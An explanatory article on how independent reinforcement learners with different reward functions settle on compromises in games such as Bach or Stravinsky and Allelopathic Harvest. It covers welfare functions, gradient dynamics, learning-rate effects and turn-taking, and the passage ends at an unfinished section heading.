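# How Learning Agents with Different Reward Functions Reach a Compromise

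## What does it mean for two learning agents to want partly different things?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which two or more agents, usually computer programs, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. For example, two agents might each have to choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert on the same evening, with no way to find out beforehand where the other is going. Each agent scores only if both go to the same concert, but the first scores more if they meet at Bach and the second scores more if they meet at Stravinsky. Both agents therefore gain from coordinating but disagree about which concert to choose.

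Such an agent "wants" Bach in the sense that its designers chose a higher score for meeting at Bach than for meeting at Stravinsky. The agent's taste is this ranking of outcomes, which doesn't depend on what the other agent does.

The same structure appears wherever two parties would both profit from an agreement but would not profit equally from every agreement. *Nash Equilibrium* (Osborne, 2004), a chapter of a game theory textbook, describes two merging firms that have used different computer technologies. Both divisions will do better with a single technology, but each would prefer its own. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché et al., 2021) describes two companies that separately train software to negotiate for them, then deploy it without having agreed on how the systems should behave towards each other.

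### Rewards, policies and Markov games

A reward function is the rule that assigns a number to each event for one agent. Training adjusts the agent to make the total of these numbers large. The total is usually discounted, so a reward *t* steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. A policy is the rule an agent has learned for choosing actions from what it observes, and it may involve chance. In a single round of the concert game there is nothing to observe, so a policy is just one number, the probability of going to Bach.

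In a Markov game, every agent picks an action at each step, and the current state and all the actions together determine each agent's reward and the probability of each next state. With two agents, agent *i* has its own reward function *R_i*(*s*, *a_1*, *a_2*), where *s* is the state and *a_1* and *a_2* are the agents' actions. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, brought this model into the field to replace the Markov decision process, which has only one agent and treats any other as a part of the environment that behaves in a fixed way. His definition allows any mixture of reward functions, but the paper covers only two agents with exactly opposed rewards, and Littman acknowledges that this simplification rules out studying cooperation. The concert game is the simplest kind of Markov game because it has only one state.

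Independent learners are agents that each update their own policy from their own reward and treat the others as part of the environment. This takes little computation, but it wrongly assumes that the environment stays fixed. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) explain in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* that each agent's improvement changes the environment the others are trying to learn about. Independent learners also know much less than the players in textbook game theory, who know every reward function in the game. A learning agent typically doesn't know its partner's reward function, and it sees only the rewards its own function returns after each action. It therefore can't directly tell that its partner scores higher at the other concert, and any compromise the two agents reach is not the result of negotiation.

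### Between identical and opposed rewards

Du and colleagues sort multi-agent problems by how the agents' rewards relate. In a cooperative problem, all agents receive the same reward. In a competitive one, the rewards sum to zero, so one agent's gain is another's loss. All other problems are mixed-motive, meaning that each agent has its own reward and has reasons both to cooperate and to compete. This last category is large. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a research suite with more than 50 environments and over 250 test scenarios, and a clear majority of the scenarios have mixed incentives. They include a version of the concert game with separate roles for a "bach_fan" and a "stravinsky_fan".

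"Mixed-motive" covers at least two different difficulties. The best-known mixed game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two suspects each decide whether to inform on the other. With Osborne's payoffs, both earn 2 if both stay quiet and 1 if both inform, but a suspect who informs on a quiet partner earns 3 and leaves the partner with 0. There is one obvious cooperative outcome, and each player has an incentive to abandon it. In the concert game, neither agent has an incentive to abandon a meeting once both expect it. The difficulty is that there are two cooperative outcomes and the agents rank them differently.

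Stastny and colleagues call a game a coordination problem if it has several equilibria that are as good as the players can jointly get, and the players must coordinate their actions to reach one of them. It is a pure coordination problem if the players are indifferent among those equilibria, and a bargaining problem if they rank them in conflicting ways. The concert game is a bargaining problem even though nobody in it makes an offer.

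### Bach or Stravinsky with numbers

Game theorists call the concert game Bach or Stravinsky, or by its older name, the Battle of the Sexes. In the version below, the first number in each cell is agent 1's reward and the second is agent 2's. Agent 1 prefers Bach, and agent 2 prefers Stravinsky.

| | Agent 2 goes to Bach | Agent 2 goes to Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 goes to Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
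| **Agent 1 goes to Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Both agents going to Bach is an equilibrium. Agent 2 earns only 2 there and would earn 3 if both went to Stravinsky, but it would earn 0 if it went to Stravinsky alone. Both agents going to Stravinsky is an equilibrium for the same reason. The two mismatches are not equilibria, because either agent could raise its reward from 0 by joining the other. These two equilibria are "pure", meaning that neither agent randomises.

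There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both agents randomise. Let *q* be the probability that agent 2 goes to Bach. Agent 1 then expects 3*q* from going to Bach and 2(1 − *q*) from going to Stravinsky. These must be equal for agent 1 to randomise, because otherwise it would do better by always choosing the option with the higher expected payoff. Setting 3*q* = 2(1 − *q*) gives *q* = 0.4. Now let *p* be the probability that agent 1 goes to Bach. Agent 2 is indifferent when 2*p* = 3(1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.6. Each agent therefore picks its favourite 60% of the time. They meet at Bach with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and at Stravinsky with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which makes 48% in all. Each earns 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 on average.

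The mixed equilibrium treats the agents equally, but each averages only 1.2, less than the 2 it would earn if it always gave way to its partner's favourite. Although the agents have a strong common interest in meeting, each earns no more than it could guarantee itself against a partner that acts only to reduce its reward. For example, agent 1 can average 1.2 whatever agent 2 does by going to Bach 40% of the time.

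The mixed equilibrium is also fragile. Osborne (2005), in *Strategic and extensive games*, points out that a player in such an equilibrium has no positive reason to keep to its probabilities, since every action it uses has the same expected reward. If agent 2 picks Stravinsky just 61% of the time instead of 60%, agent 1 expects 1.22 from Stravinsky and 1.17 from Bach, so its best reply is always to choose Stravinsky. Osborne also interprets the same probabilities in a way that suits populations better than pairs. In each role, 60% of agents always go to their favourite concert, 40% always go to the other, and chance decides who meets whom.

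The mixed equilibrium gets worse as the agents' tastes diverge. Suppose a meeting pays 4 to the agent whose favourite it is and 1 to the other, so that the total is still 5. By the same calculation, each agent picks its favourite 80% of the time, so they meet on only 32% of occasions and earn an average of 0.8 each. If a meeting paid both agents 2.5 wherever it took place, they would randomise evenly, meet half the time and earn an average of 1.25 each.

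A coin toss that both agents can see removes the loss. Suppose both go to Bach on heads and to Stravinsky on tails. They always meet, and each earns 3 half the time and 2 the other half, or 2.5 on average. Neither gains by ignoring the coin. On heads, for example, agent 2 earns 2 by going to Bach but would earn 0 by going to Stravinsky. This is a correlated equilibrium, in which each player acts on a signal, the players' signals may be related, and no player gains by departing from what its signal prescribes. Osborne credits the concept to Robert Aumann, who introduced it in 1974.

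Sharing the coin matters. If the agents toss separate coins, however weighted, and their average rewards are equal, each can get at most 1.25. They reach this when both choose each composer half the time, but agent 1 then has a reason to switch to always choosing Bach, since it expects 1.5 from Bach and only 1 from Stravinsky. A coin that both can see isn't enough by itself, because both must have learned to respond to it in the same way, and the equilibria in which both ignore it still exist.

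### Ways of ranking the outcomes

An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome makes one agent better off without making another worse off. Both pure equilibria and the shared coin are Pareto-optimal. The mixed equilibrium is not, because each of those alternatives gives both agents more reward.

Pareto-optimality is a weak guide to what the agents ought to do. Stastny and colleagues illustrate this with a concert game whose two equilibria have payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). Both are Pareto-optimal, since agent 2 loses one point in moving from the second to the first, but few people would call the second a reasonable outcome.

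Welfare functions go further. A welfare function is a formula that ranks joint outcomes by combining the agents' payoffs. Some of these formulas also need the disagreement point, which is what each agent receives if coordination fails, here (0, 0). Writing *V_1* and *V_2* for the agents' expected rewards and *d_1* and *d_2* for their disagreement payoffs, the three that matter most are these:

- Utilitarian: the sum, *V_1* + *V_2*.
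- Egalitarian: the smaller of the two gains, min(*V_1* − *d_1*, *V_2* − *d_2*), among Pareto-optimal outcomes.
- Nash: the product of the gains, (*V_1* − *d_1*) × (*V_2* − *d_2*).

Applied to the concert game they give the following values. The last row fails the Pareto test and is there for comparison.

| Outcome | Rewards | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Bach | 3, 2 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
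| Always Stravinsky | 2, 3 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Shared fair coin | 2.5, 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 1.2, 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.44 |

Stastny and colleagues argue that in a symmetric game like this one, every impartial welfare function (one that gives the same answer if the agents swap places) recommends the fair coin. This is only loosely true of the sum, which ranks the coin equal to always going to Bach because it doesn't depend on who gets the extra point.

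In an asymmetric game, maximizing the sum, the minimum or the product of the two agents' payoffs can lead to different outcomes. Suppose the payoffs are (4, 1) if they meet at Bach and (2, 2) if they meet at Stravinsky. The sum is higher at Bach (5 against 4), while the minimum is higher at Stravinsky (2 against 1). The product is 4 at either concert, but choosing between them with a fair coin gives expected payoffs of (3, 1.5), which raises the product to 4.5. Stastny and colleagues use a game with this pattern to show that reasonable people could defend three different answers.

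The scale of the payoffs also matters when they are rewards that a designer has written down. Multiplying all of agent 2's rewards by ten doesn't change how it ranks policies, so in principle it should learn the same behaviour. But the original concert game now pays (3, 20) at Bach and (2, 30) at Stravinsky. The sum is highest at Stravinsky, the minimum is highest at Bach, and only the product is still highest for the fair coin. Using the sum or the minimum therefore assumes that a point for one agent is comparable with a point for the other.

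The other detail is the fallback, which is the reward each agent gets when the two fail to meet. If agent 1 gets 1 and agent 2 gets 0, the product of their gains over the fallback is 2 × 2 = 4 when they always go to Bach, 3.75 with the fair coin and 3 when they always go to Stravinsky. Agent 1's better fallback has moved the Nash choice from the coin to Bach, its favourite, though the rewards for meeting are unchanged. Penalising an agent for its partner's success changes those rewards too, and can make failing to meet the better result for one agent.

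### Four forms of compromise

An observer can use a welfare function to evaluate the behaviour of independent learners afterwards, but the learners do not use one themselves. Their behaviour can take several forms.

The simplest compromise is concession, in which one agent always accepts the other's favourite outcome. In the concert game, this is one of the two pure equilibria, where one agent gets a reward of 3 and the other gets 2. Concession needs no memory or signal, so simple policies can easily express it. It also hides the preference of the agent that gives way. If the pair has settled on Stravinsky, agent 1 goes to Stravinsky every time, and someone who watched only its choices would think it preferred Stravinsky.

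Under alternation, the agents take turns getting their favourite outcome. Each averages 2.5, as with the coin, but the game has to repeat and each agent has to know whose turn it is, either by remembering the last round or by observing something like a clock. Discounting gives a small edge to the agent whose favourite comes first. With γ = 0.9 and Bach in the first round, the discounted averages are about 2.53 for agent 1 and 2.47 for agent 2.

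The agents need not take equal turns. If they meet at Bach in seven rounds out of ten, they average 2.7 and 2.3. When a game repeats without end, results known as the folk theorems imply that any feasible pair of average rewards can be an equilibrium if each agent gets at least what it could guarantee itself whatever the other does, which here is 1.2. Repetition therefore makes fair arrangements possible, but also many unfair and wasteful ones, and equilibrium reasoning does not determine which one the agents will reach.

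A shared random device, such as the coin, gives each agent the same average payoff as strict alternation and works even when the game is played only once. It is fair only before the toss, since in a single evening one agent gets 3 and the other gets 2. It requires a signal that both agents observe.

The remaining form of compromise is a third outcome that is neither agent's favourite. For example, the agents could also meet at a jazz concert that gives each a reward of 2.4. Compared with concession, the agent that would have conceded gains 0.4 and the other loses 0.6. The sum of their rewards is 4.8, below the 5 from concession, and the product is 5.76, below 6. Only the egalitarian function ranks jazz above concession. A shared coin would be better for both agents on average, but jazz is still useful when they have no coin and meet only once, because it gives them equal rewards in that one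 meeting.

Choosing a middle outcome is a separate problem when there are many alternatives. Echenique and Núñez (2026), in *Compromise by “multimatum”*, study two agents choosing from a large or infinite set of policies. They put both agents' preferences on a common scale and use it to define an efficient compromise. They also design a procedure in which the agents take turns proposing sets of alternatives from which the other must choose, and prove that agents who reason ahead at every stage will reach that compromise. Independent learners have no such procedure unless someone builds one into their environment.

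"Compromise equilibrium" is a convenient name for what all four forms share, a stable joint behaviour that beats failed coordination for every agent but is not every agent's favourite. The phrase is a description, not a standard solution concept like Nash equilibrium, and similar wording elsewhere can mean something else. In *Compromise, Don't Optimize* (2021), for instance, a single player who is unsure what to believe compromises by picking the action that balances the losses she might suffer under each of her beliefs. The description used here includes plain concession, which the agent that gets its way might not call a compromise. It excludes the mixed equilibrium, which beats failure, at 1.2 against 0, but breaks down if a partner's habits shift by one point.

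## How do two independent learners end up on one of several outcomes?

Once both agents in the concert game choose Bach, or both choose Stravinsky, neither has a reason to switch. Which concert learning agents reach depends on where their policies start and how each agent learns. The simplest learning rule is gradient ascent, in which an agent repeatedly makes a small change to its policy in the direction that raises its expected reward. Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, worked out what this rule does in every two-player, two-action game.

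### Gradient ascent in the concert game

As before, *p* and *q* are the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 go to Bach. Their expected rewards are:

- *V_1* = 3*pq* + 2(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)
- *V_2* = 2*pq* + 3(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

Each agent's gradient is the rate at which its expected reward changes as it raises its own probability of going to Bach. For agent 1 this is 3*q* − 2(1 − *q*) = 5*q* − 2, and for agent 2 it is 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 3.

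Singh and colleagues assume that both players know all the payoffs and see each other's exact probabilities. Independent learners know neither, but each can still estimate its gradient by comparing its own average rewards at the two concerts.

Agent 1 therefore moves towards Bach whenever *q* is above 0.4, and agent 2 whenever *p* is above 0.6. Both gradients are zero at the mixed equilibrium, (0.6, 0.4). If the agents have equal learning rates, the sum *p* + *q* changes at a rate proportional to 5(*p* + *q* − 1), so any gap between the sum and 1 grows. The difference *p* − *q* changes at a rate proportional to −5(*p* − *q* − 0.2), so any gap between the difference and 0.2 shrinks. The mixed equilibrium attracts the agents in one direction and repels them in another, so it is a saddle point.

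A pair that starts above the line *p* + *q* = 1 ends at Bach, and a pair that starts below it ends at Stravinsky. Only a pair that starts exactly on the line converges to the mixed equilibrium. The set of starting points that lead to an outcome is called its basin of attraction, and here the basins of Bach and Stravinsky each cover half of all starting points.

The table shows the path of a pair that starts at (0.7, 0.35), just above the line. At every step, each agent changes its probability by 0.05 times its gradient, and neither probability can go above 1.

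| Step | *p* | *q* | Agent 1's gradient | Agent 2's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.350 | −0.250 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.688 | 0.375 | −0.125 | 0.438 |
| 2 | 0.681 | 0.397 | −0.016 | 0.406 |
| 3 | 0.680 | 0.417 | 0.086 | 0.402 |
| 6 | 0.709 | 0.482 | 0.410 | 0.544 |
| 10 | 0.837 | 0.629 | 1.143 | 1.185 |
| 13 | 1.000 | 0.853 | 2.265 | 2.000 |
| 15 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.000 | 2.000 |

At first, each agent moves toward the other's preference. Agent 1 goes to Bach slightly less often because agent 2 is rarely there, and agent 2 goes to Bach more often because agent 1 usually is. By the third step *q* has passed 0.4, so agent 1 starts going to Bach more often again. From then on, each agent's move toward Bach gives the other more reason to choose it. If agent 2 had started at 0.25 instead of 0.35, the pair would have ended at Stravinsky.

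If both starting probabilities are drawn uniformly at random, the two outcomes are equally likely and each agent can expect 2.5 before training begins. The average is the same as with the shared coin, but here the random draw happens only once, and afterwards the same agent always concedes.

### When one agent learns faster

An untrained agent often chooses each action with equal probability, which puts the pair at (0.5, 0.5), exactly on the dividing line. With equal learning rates and exact gradients, the pair would move to the mixed equilibrium. In practice, random variation in the rewards pushes it to one side. A difference in learning rates also pushes it to one side, in a predictable direction.

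Let agent 1's learning rate be *a* and agent 2's be *b*. The dividing line still passes through (0.6, 0.4), but it tilts. The pair ends at Bach if

√*b* (*p* − 0.6) + √*a* (*q* − 0.4) > 0.

At (0.5, 0.5) the left side is 0.1(√*a* − √*b*), which is positive when agent 1 is faster, so the faster learner gets its favourite. Suppose agent 1 uses steps of 0.1 times its gradient and agent 2 uses 0.025. Each starts by moving towards its own favourite, because that has the higher expected reward when its partner chooses evenly. After three steps *p* is 0.634, while *q* has only fallen to 0.480. Agent 2 then reverses direction, because it does better at Bach once *p* passes 0.6, and this happens long before *q* could fall to 0.4.

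If the same two agents start at (0.9, 0.1), each already chooses its favourite almost every time. Both do badly and begin to shift towards the other's favourite, but agent 1 shifts four times as fast for the same gradient. After three steps *p* is 0.497 and *q* is 0.159, so agent 2 again does better by choosing Stravinsky. The pair ends at Stravinsky, which agent 1, the faster learner, likes less.

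The extreme case of a slow learner is an agent that never changes its policy. If agent 1 always chooses its favourite, Bach, *p* stays at 1 and agent 2's gradient is always 2, so agent 2 learns to go to Bach and agent 1 gets 3. Not learning only helps an agent that is already past its partner's threshold, however. If *p* stays at 0.5, agent 2's gradient is −0.5, so agent 2 learns to go to Stravinsky and agent 1 averages 1. An agent therefore benefits from learning quickly until it passes its partner's threshold, because it has to do so before the partner passes the agent's threshold. After that, learning slowly helps it stay there.

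Averaged over all possible starts, learning faster gives an agent a modest advantage. An agent that learns four times as fast as its partner reaches its preferred outcome from 55% of starts, and this share stays below 60% however large the ratio of learning rates becomes. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, treat the size of each basin as the probability of its outcome. By that method, an agent that learns four times as fast as its partner in the concert game gets an average reward of 2.55, while its partner gets 2.45.

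### The Red King effect

Biologists studied the same problem earlier in species that help each other but benefit unequally. In *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) argued that evolving slowly lets a species commit to threats and so bargain more effectively with its partner. The name reverses the Red Queen, the older idea that a species must keep evolving quickly just to hold its place.

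Gokhale and Traulsen (2013) showed in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* that either the slower-evolving or the faster-evolving species can have the advantage. Their two species play a snowdrift game, in which each side prefers to be selfish if the other is generous, but someone has to be generous for either to benefit. The slower species tends to gain when each side is generous more than half the time at the mixed equilibrium, and the faster species may gain when that proportion is less than half. In the two-player version the proportion is two thirds, and a species evolving at an eighth of its partner's speed reaches its preferred outcome from most starting points. With twenty players the proportion falls to 0.063, and the faster species reaches its preferred outcome from most starting points.

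In the concert game, being generous means going to the partner's favourite, which each agent does 40% of the time at the mixed equilibrium. This is below half, so the faster learner's favourite outcome has the larger basin. The two-player snowdrift game differs because two generous players share the cost and both still benefit, whereas in the concert game they miss each other and both get 0. Gao and colleagues found that adding a reward for joint cooperation can turn an advantage for the faster species into one for the slower.

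*Evolution of noisy learning in games* (2025) looks at a related trait, payoff sensitivity, which is how strongly a difference in payoffs affects a player's choices. In its snowdrift example, a player does better with high sensitivity if its opponent's is low, and with low sensitivity if its opponent's is high. Choosing a sensitivity is therefore another game, in which the players do best by choosing differently from each other.

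None of these advantages reflects fairness. Agent 1's gradient contains no term for agent 2's reward, and swapping the two learning rates at (0.5, 0.5) changes which agent gets its preferred outcome, even though both reward functions stay the same. Multiplying all of agent 2's rewards by ten doesn't change its preferences either, but makes its gradient ten times larger. This has the same effect as multiplying its learning rate by ten, unless the training method rescales rewards first.

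The agent with more at stake can end up with the outcome it likes less. *The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (2025) models how researchers share authorship and finds that senior researchers who are expected to contribute more also lose more when a collaboration fails. They therefore adapt faster and end up accepting a norm that can deny them first-author credit they deserved.

### Fixed agents and a learner that half concedes

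In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) simulated the concert game with the same payoffs of 3 and 2, using three kinds of agent. The standard learner used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward from each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. The "learning human" also used Q-learning, but chose actions using a formula from prospect theory, a model of human choice in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and are less sensitive to differences further from that point. The "aware human" knew all the payoffs and did not learn. It worked out the partner's best reply to each of its actions, then chose the action that gave it the best result.

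Each run lasted 50,000 steps, while the learners' rate of random exploration fell from 30% to 1%. Waldner and colleagues judged the outcome by the last 5,000 steps. They also varied the reference point, basing it on the agent's own recent rewards, its partner's recent rewards or its own value estimates.

The aware human always chose its favourite, because it assumed that its partner would follow. Every learner did follow, so the aware human got its preferred outcome each time. When two aware humans played each other, each held out for its own favourite, so they never met and earned nothing for the whole run. Such a deadlock is permanent only if neither agent responds to its losses. Two gradient learners would not stay stuck, because their gradients at (1, 0) are −2 and 2, so both start to give way.

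Against other learners, the learning human went to its partner's favourite about 90% of the time and to its own about 10% when its reference point followed recent rewards, either its own or its partner's. Gradient ascent would not predict this mixture. The partner never went to the learning human's favourite, so those visits earned neither agent anything. The learning human would therefore average about 1.8 instead of the 2 it would get by conceding fully, and the partner would average about 2.7 instead of 3.

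The learning human's own estimates ranked the conceding action higher, so this was not a mistake about which action gave more reward. Waldner and colleagues attribute the mixture to both estimates being so far above the reference point that the prospect-theory formula made them look nearly the same. When they based the reference point on the estimates themselves, the mixture disappeared. All agents also treated two actions as tied when their values differed by less than 0.1, and then chose between them almost at random, which may have contributed. The experiments did not vary this threshold, so they can't show how much of the 10% came from it.

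The outcomes of some pairings changed when agents could remember the last two rounds. When the learning human was player 1, the standard learner was player 2, and the reference point again followed recent rewards, each agent chose each concert half the time. With the roles reversed, they settled on the standard learner's favourite. The frequencies alone don't show whether the agents who split their choices evenly were taking turns, which would earn each 2.5, or choosing independently, which would earn each 1.25.

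### Insistence as information

*Stubborn* (Rachum, Nakar and Mirsky, 2023), an earlier environment, tested whether a neural-network agent gives way to an insistent partner. Two agents chose between a left and a right prize, each worth between 0 and 10. If they agreed, both received the value of the prize they chose. If they disagreed, both got 0 and chose again, for up to 40 turns per episode. Each agent saw only its own noisy estimates of the two values.

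Rachum and colleagues trained the agents for 5,000 generations using proximal policy optimisation, a common method that limits how far a policy can change in one update. After training, when an agent estimated the left prize to be worth 5 points more, it was more likely to give way the longer its partner had held out for the right prize.

Unlike in the concert game, the two agents here always receive the same reward. They disagree about which prize is bigger, so a partner's insistence is evidence that the other prize may be better. In the concert game, agent 1 learns nothing from agent 2's insistence on Stravinsky about how much it would enjoy Stravinsky itself. It gives way only because it can't meet agent 2 anywhere else. Rachum and colleagues also gave the agents estimates of different accuracy, hoping that the better-informed agent would learn to insist more, but it did not. Their positive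 result comes from a single setup, which they describe as preliminary.

### Loss aversion and taking turns

So far, the agents have mostly ended with one side conceding. *Loss Aversion Fosters Coordination Among Independent Reinforcement Learners* (Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla, 2020) studies when Q-learners take turns instead. Two agents play the Battle of the Exes, choosing between a high-reward and a low-reward spot, and both get nothing if they choose the same one. Both prefer the same spot but need to avoid each other, so the game has the structure of the concert game with one agent's actions relabelled. Each agent can see the outcome of the previous round, so it has enough information to alternate.

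With ordinary rewards, the pairs could always learn to take turns when choices were made in advance, but only with a discount factor above 0.995, a learning rate below 0.5 and more than 100,000 rounds. Human pairs needed about 25. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla then changed the reward so that an agent lost something whenever its partner had recently done better:

*U_i* = *r_i* − α max(0, *R_j* − *R_i*)

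Here *r_i* is agent *i*'s reward in the current round, *R_i* and *R_j* are the two agents' totals over the last two rounds, and α sets the strength of what they call loss aversion. They trained 100 pairs for 10,000 rounds with a discount factor of 0.9. Turn-taking appeared sooner with α = 0.5 than with α = 0. It also appeared in a version where agents could change direction while moving. Without loss aversion, agents in that version learned to put off the decision indefinitely by continually switching direction.

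The formula makes always conceding less attractive, because an agent that always takes the low reward falls behind its partner and is penalized every round. Loss aversion here changes the agents' preferences, since each agent's score now depends on what its partner receives. The result therefore doesn't show that agents with the original rewards would share.

High scores on Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla's measure of success can be misleading. The score is the number of high-reward wins by the agent with fewer, divided by the number by the agent with more. Two agents that choose at random will therefore score close to 1 over a long run, and so will a pair in which one agent wins the first 5,000 rounds and the other wins the next 5,000. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla even assigned a score of 1 when neither agent won the high reward, and they reported that some pairs might collide forever.

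In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested how much such measures can miss. They developed scores that depend on the order of wins and used them to compare Q-learners with agents that acted at random. In their game, two to ten agents compete for one prize, and an agent that reaches it alone gets the full reward. Reward fairness was often above 0.9, yet the learners alternated less than the random agents on every order-sensitive score. On the main measure, the learners scored 34% to 74% below the random agents.

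This doesn't directly overturn the earlier finding. The two games differ even with two agents, because an agent that holds back in the newer game gets 0, while one that takes the low spot in the Battle of the Exes still gets some reward. Papadopoulos and colleagues also trained their pairs for only 1,000 rounds, whereas ordinary Q-learners needed 100,000 in the earlier work. But their results show that an equal split of wins is weak evidence of turn-taking without a comparison against chance.

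### From two actions to deep networks

The gradient calculation assumes that an agent directly adjusts its policy as a single number. A neural network instead adjusts internal parameters that produce a score for each action, and usually converts those scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. In the two-action case, ordinary gradient ascent on the scores multiplies the speed at which *p* changes by [*p*(1 − *p*)]². For the same gradient, an agent with *p* = 0.99 then moves more than 600 times more slowly than one with *p* = 0.5. With equal learning rates the dividing line is still *p* + *q* = 1, but a nearly certain agent now changes its policy slowly because of how the policy is represented, whatever its reward function.

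Larger games may also not divide neatly into two basins. Singh and colleagues proved that in any two-player, two-action game the agents' average rewards approach those of some Nash equilibrium, even if their policies keep cycling. They left games with many actions, and policies with many parameters, to future work. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) extends one part of the result, showing that standard gradient learning is always unstable at an isolated equilibrium in which every player gives every action some probability. Convergence to a pure equilibrium is less reliable in larger games. *Agentic Markets* (2025) shows that gradient learners can miss a pure equilibrium from some starting points, even when it is the only one and any player would do worse by leaving it.

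Experiments with deep networks are harder to interpret, because a failure to coordinate might come from the learning process or from limits on what the network can represent. *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore uses agents that store every value in a table. Papadopoulos and colleagues compared the two kinds of learner directly in one test, with three agents and 4,721 rounds of training. On their main alternation score, a deep Q-network reached 0.126, the table-based learner 0.134 and random play 0.359. The network was not the main obstacle in that test, but one small test can't establish what larger networks or longer training would do.

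## When does a large group with different tastes settle on one convention?

In a large group, one agent can rarely change the outcome alone, and reaching a good outcome may take work that each agent would rather leave to others. Köster, McKee and colleagues studied both problems in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020), using a game called Allelopathic Harvest, named after the way some plants affect their neighbours' growth. The agents share a field of berry plants. They would all eat more if most plants had the same colour, but they disagree about which colour it should be. With two colours and two groups, the game has the same strategic structure as the concert game. A colour is a convention if the agents come to favour it because the others do, even though another colour could have worked.

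### The berry field

Twenty-four agents move around a grid that holds 685 berry plants in five colours. Each episode lasts 8,000 steps and starts with 137 unripe plants of each colour. An agent eats a ripe berry by walking over it, which makes the plant unripe again. In the default version, an agent scores 2 for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other.

Agents can also fire two kinds of beam, neither of which earns any reward directly. A planting beam changes an unripe plant to a colour of the agent's choice and turns the agent the same colour, so others can see what it last planted. A zapping beam removes another agent from the game for 200 steps, and the agent that fired it must wait 200 steps before firing again.

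An unripe plant's chance of ripening at each step rises more than proportionally with the number of plants of its colour. The formula in the appendix gives probabilities above 1 at high counts, so it can't be taken literally, but a simpler formula shows the effect. Suppose the ripening rate is proportional to the cube of a colour's share of the plants. With five equally common colours, every plant ripens at 0.2³ = 0.008 of the maximum rate, so a field of one colour ripens 125 times as fast.

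The agents learn independently. Each has its own neural network and sees only an 11-by-11 window of the grid. They start without knowing the rules, including the link between colour and ripening. Their learning is "model-free", meaning that they gradually adjust their behaviour from past rewards and don't plan ahead with a model of the game. Köster and colleagues compare this to habit. They wanted to test whether conventions can form without the explicit reasoning that classical game theory assumes.

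### Two obstacles and four settings

The first obstacle is the start-up problem. Early in training, few agents plant consistently, so an agent that plants its favourite colour may be wasting its time. The second is the free-rider problem. Everyone benefits when one colour spreads, but an agent that plants loses eating time, so each does better if the others do the planting. Köster and colleagues separated the two problems by varying the starting field and the agents' tastes.

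| Starting field | Agents' tastes | Obstacle | Berries eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| All yellow | All prefer yellow | None | Most |
| All yellow | Four equal groups with different favourites | None, but unequal rewards | Most |
| Five equal colours | All the same | Free-riding | Fewer |
| Five equal colours | Four equal groups with different favourites | Free-riding and start-up | Fewest |

The first and third settings differ only in the starting field, so the gap between them shows how much the agents lose by having to build a convention that nobody opposes. Disagreement accounts for the gap between the third and fourth settings, which differ only in the agents' tastes. The agents also zapped each other more in the fourth setting.

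In the second setting, three quarters of the agents would score twice as much per berry if the field were their favourite colour. They still learned to leave the yellow field alone, and eventually stopped planting and zapping. Different tastes can therefore prevent a convention from forming without disrupting one that already exists.

### Why no agent replants a single-colour field

Köster and colleagues also proved that a single-colour field is a Nash equilibrium under certain conditions. Suppose all the plants are yellow, every other agent keeps them yellow, and one agent that prefers red considers recolouring a share *d* of the field. Let *F*(*x*) be the ripening rate of a colour with share *x*, and let *t* be the agent's reward for a red berry divided by its reward for a yellow one.

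Yellow's ripening rate falls from *F*(1) to *F*(1 − *d*), while red's rises to *F*(*d*). The agent gains *t* × *F*(*d*) from red and loses *F*(1) − *F*(1 − *d*) from yellow. Replanting doesn't pay if

*t* < [*F*(1) − *F*(1 − *d*)] / *F*(*d*).

With *F*(*x*) = *x*³ and *d* = 0.2, the right side is (1 − 0.512) / 0.008 = 61. An agent that could recolour a fifth of the field alone would therefore have to like red berries 61 times as much as yellow ones to gain from doing so. In most of the experiments, this ratio, *t*, was 2. The required ratio falls as one agent can recolour more of the field, but it is still 7 at *d* = 0.5.

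The proof uses the ripening rate of a single plant in place of the harvest from a whole colour. The harvest also depends on how many plants have that colour, so *x* × *F*(*x*) is a better measure. This raises the limit in the example from 61 to 369, which makes the equilibrium more secure.

The correction matters more for later versions of the game. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced a version with 16 agents and three colours, where each colour's ripening rate is proportional to its number of plants. Agapiou and colleagues kept this rule in Melting Pot 2.0. Under this rule, the original formula gives a limit of 1, so any agent with a different favourite would seem to gain by replanting. The correction, which also counts the plants, raises the limit to 9 at *d* = 0.2. An agent with *t* = 2 then has no reason to replant unless it can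 recolour more than two thirds of the field alone.

### Why planting stops at 58%

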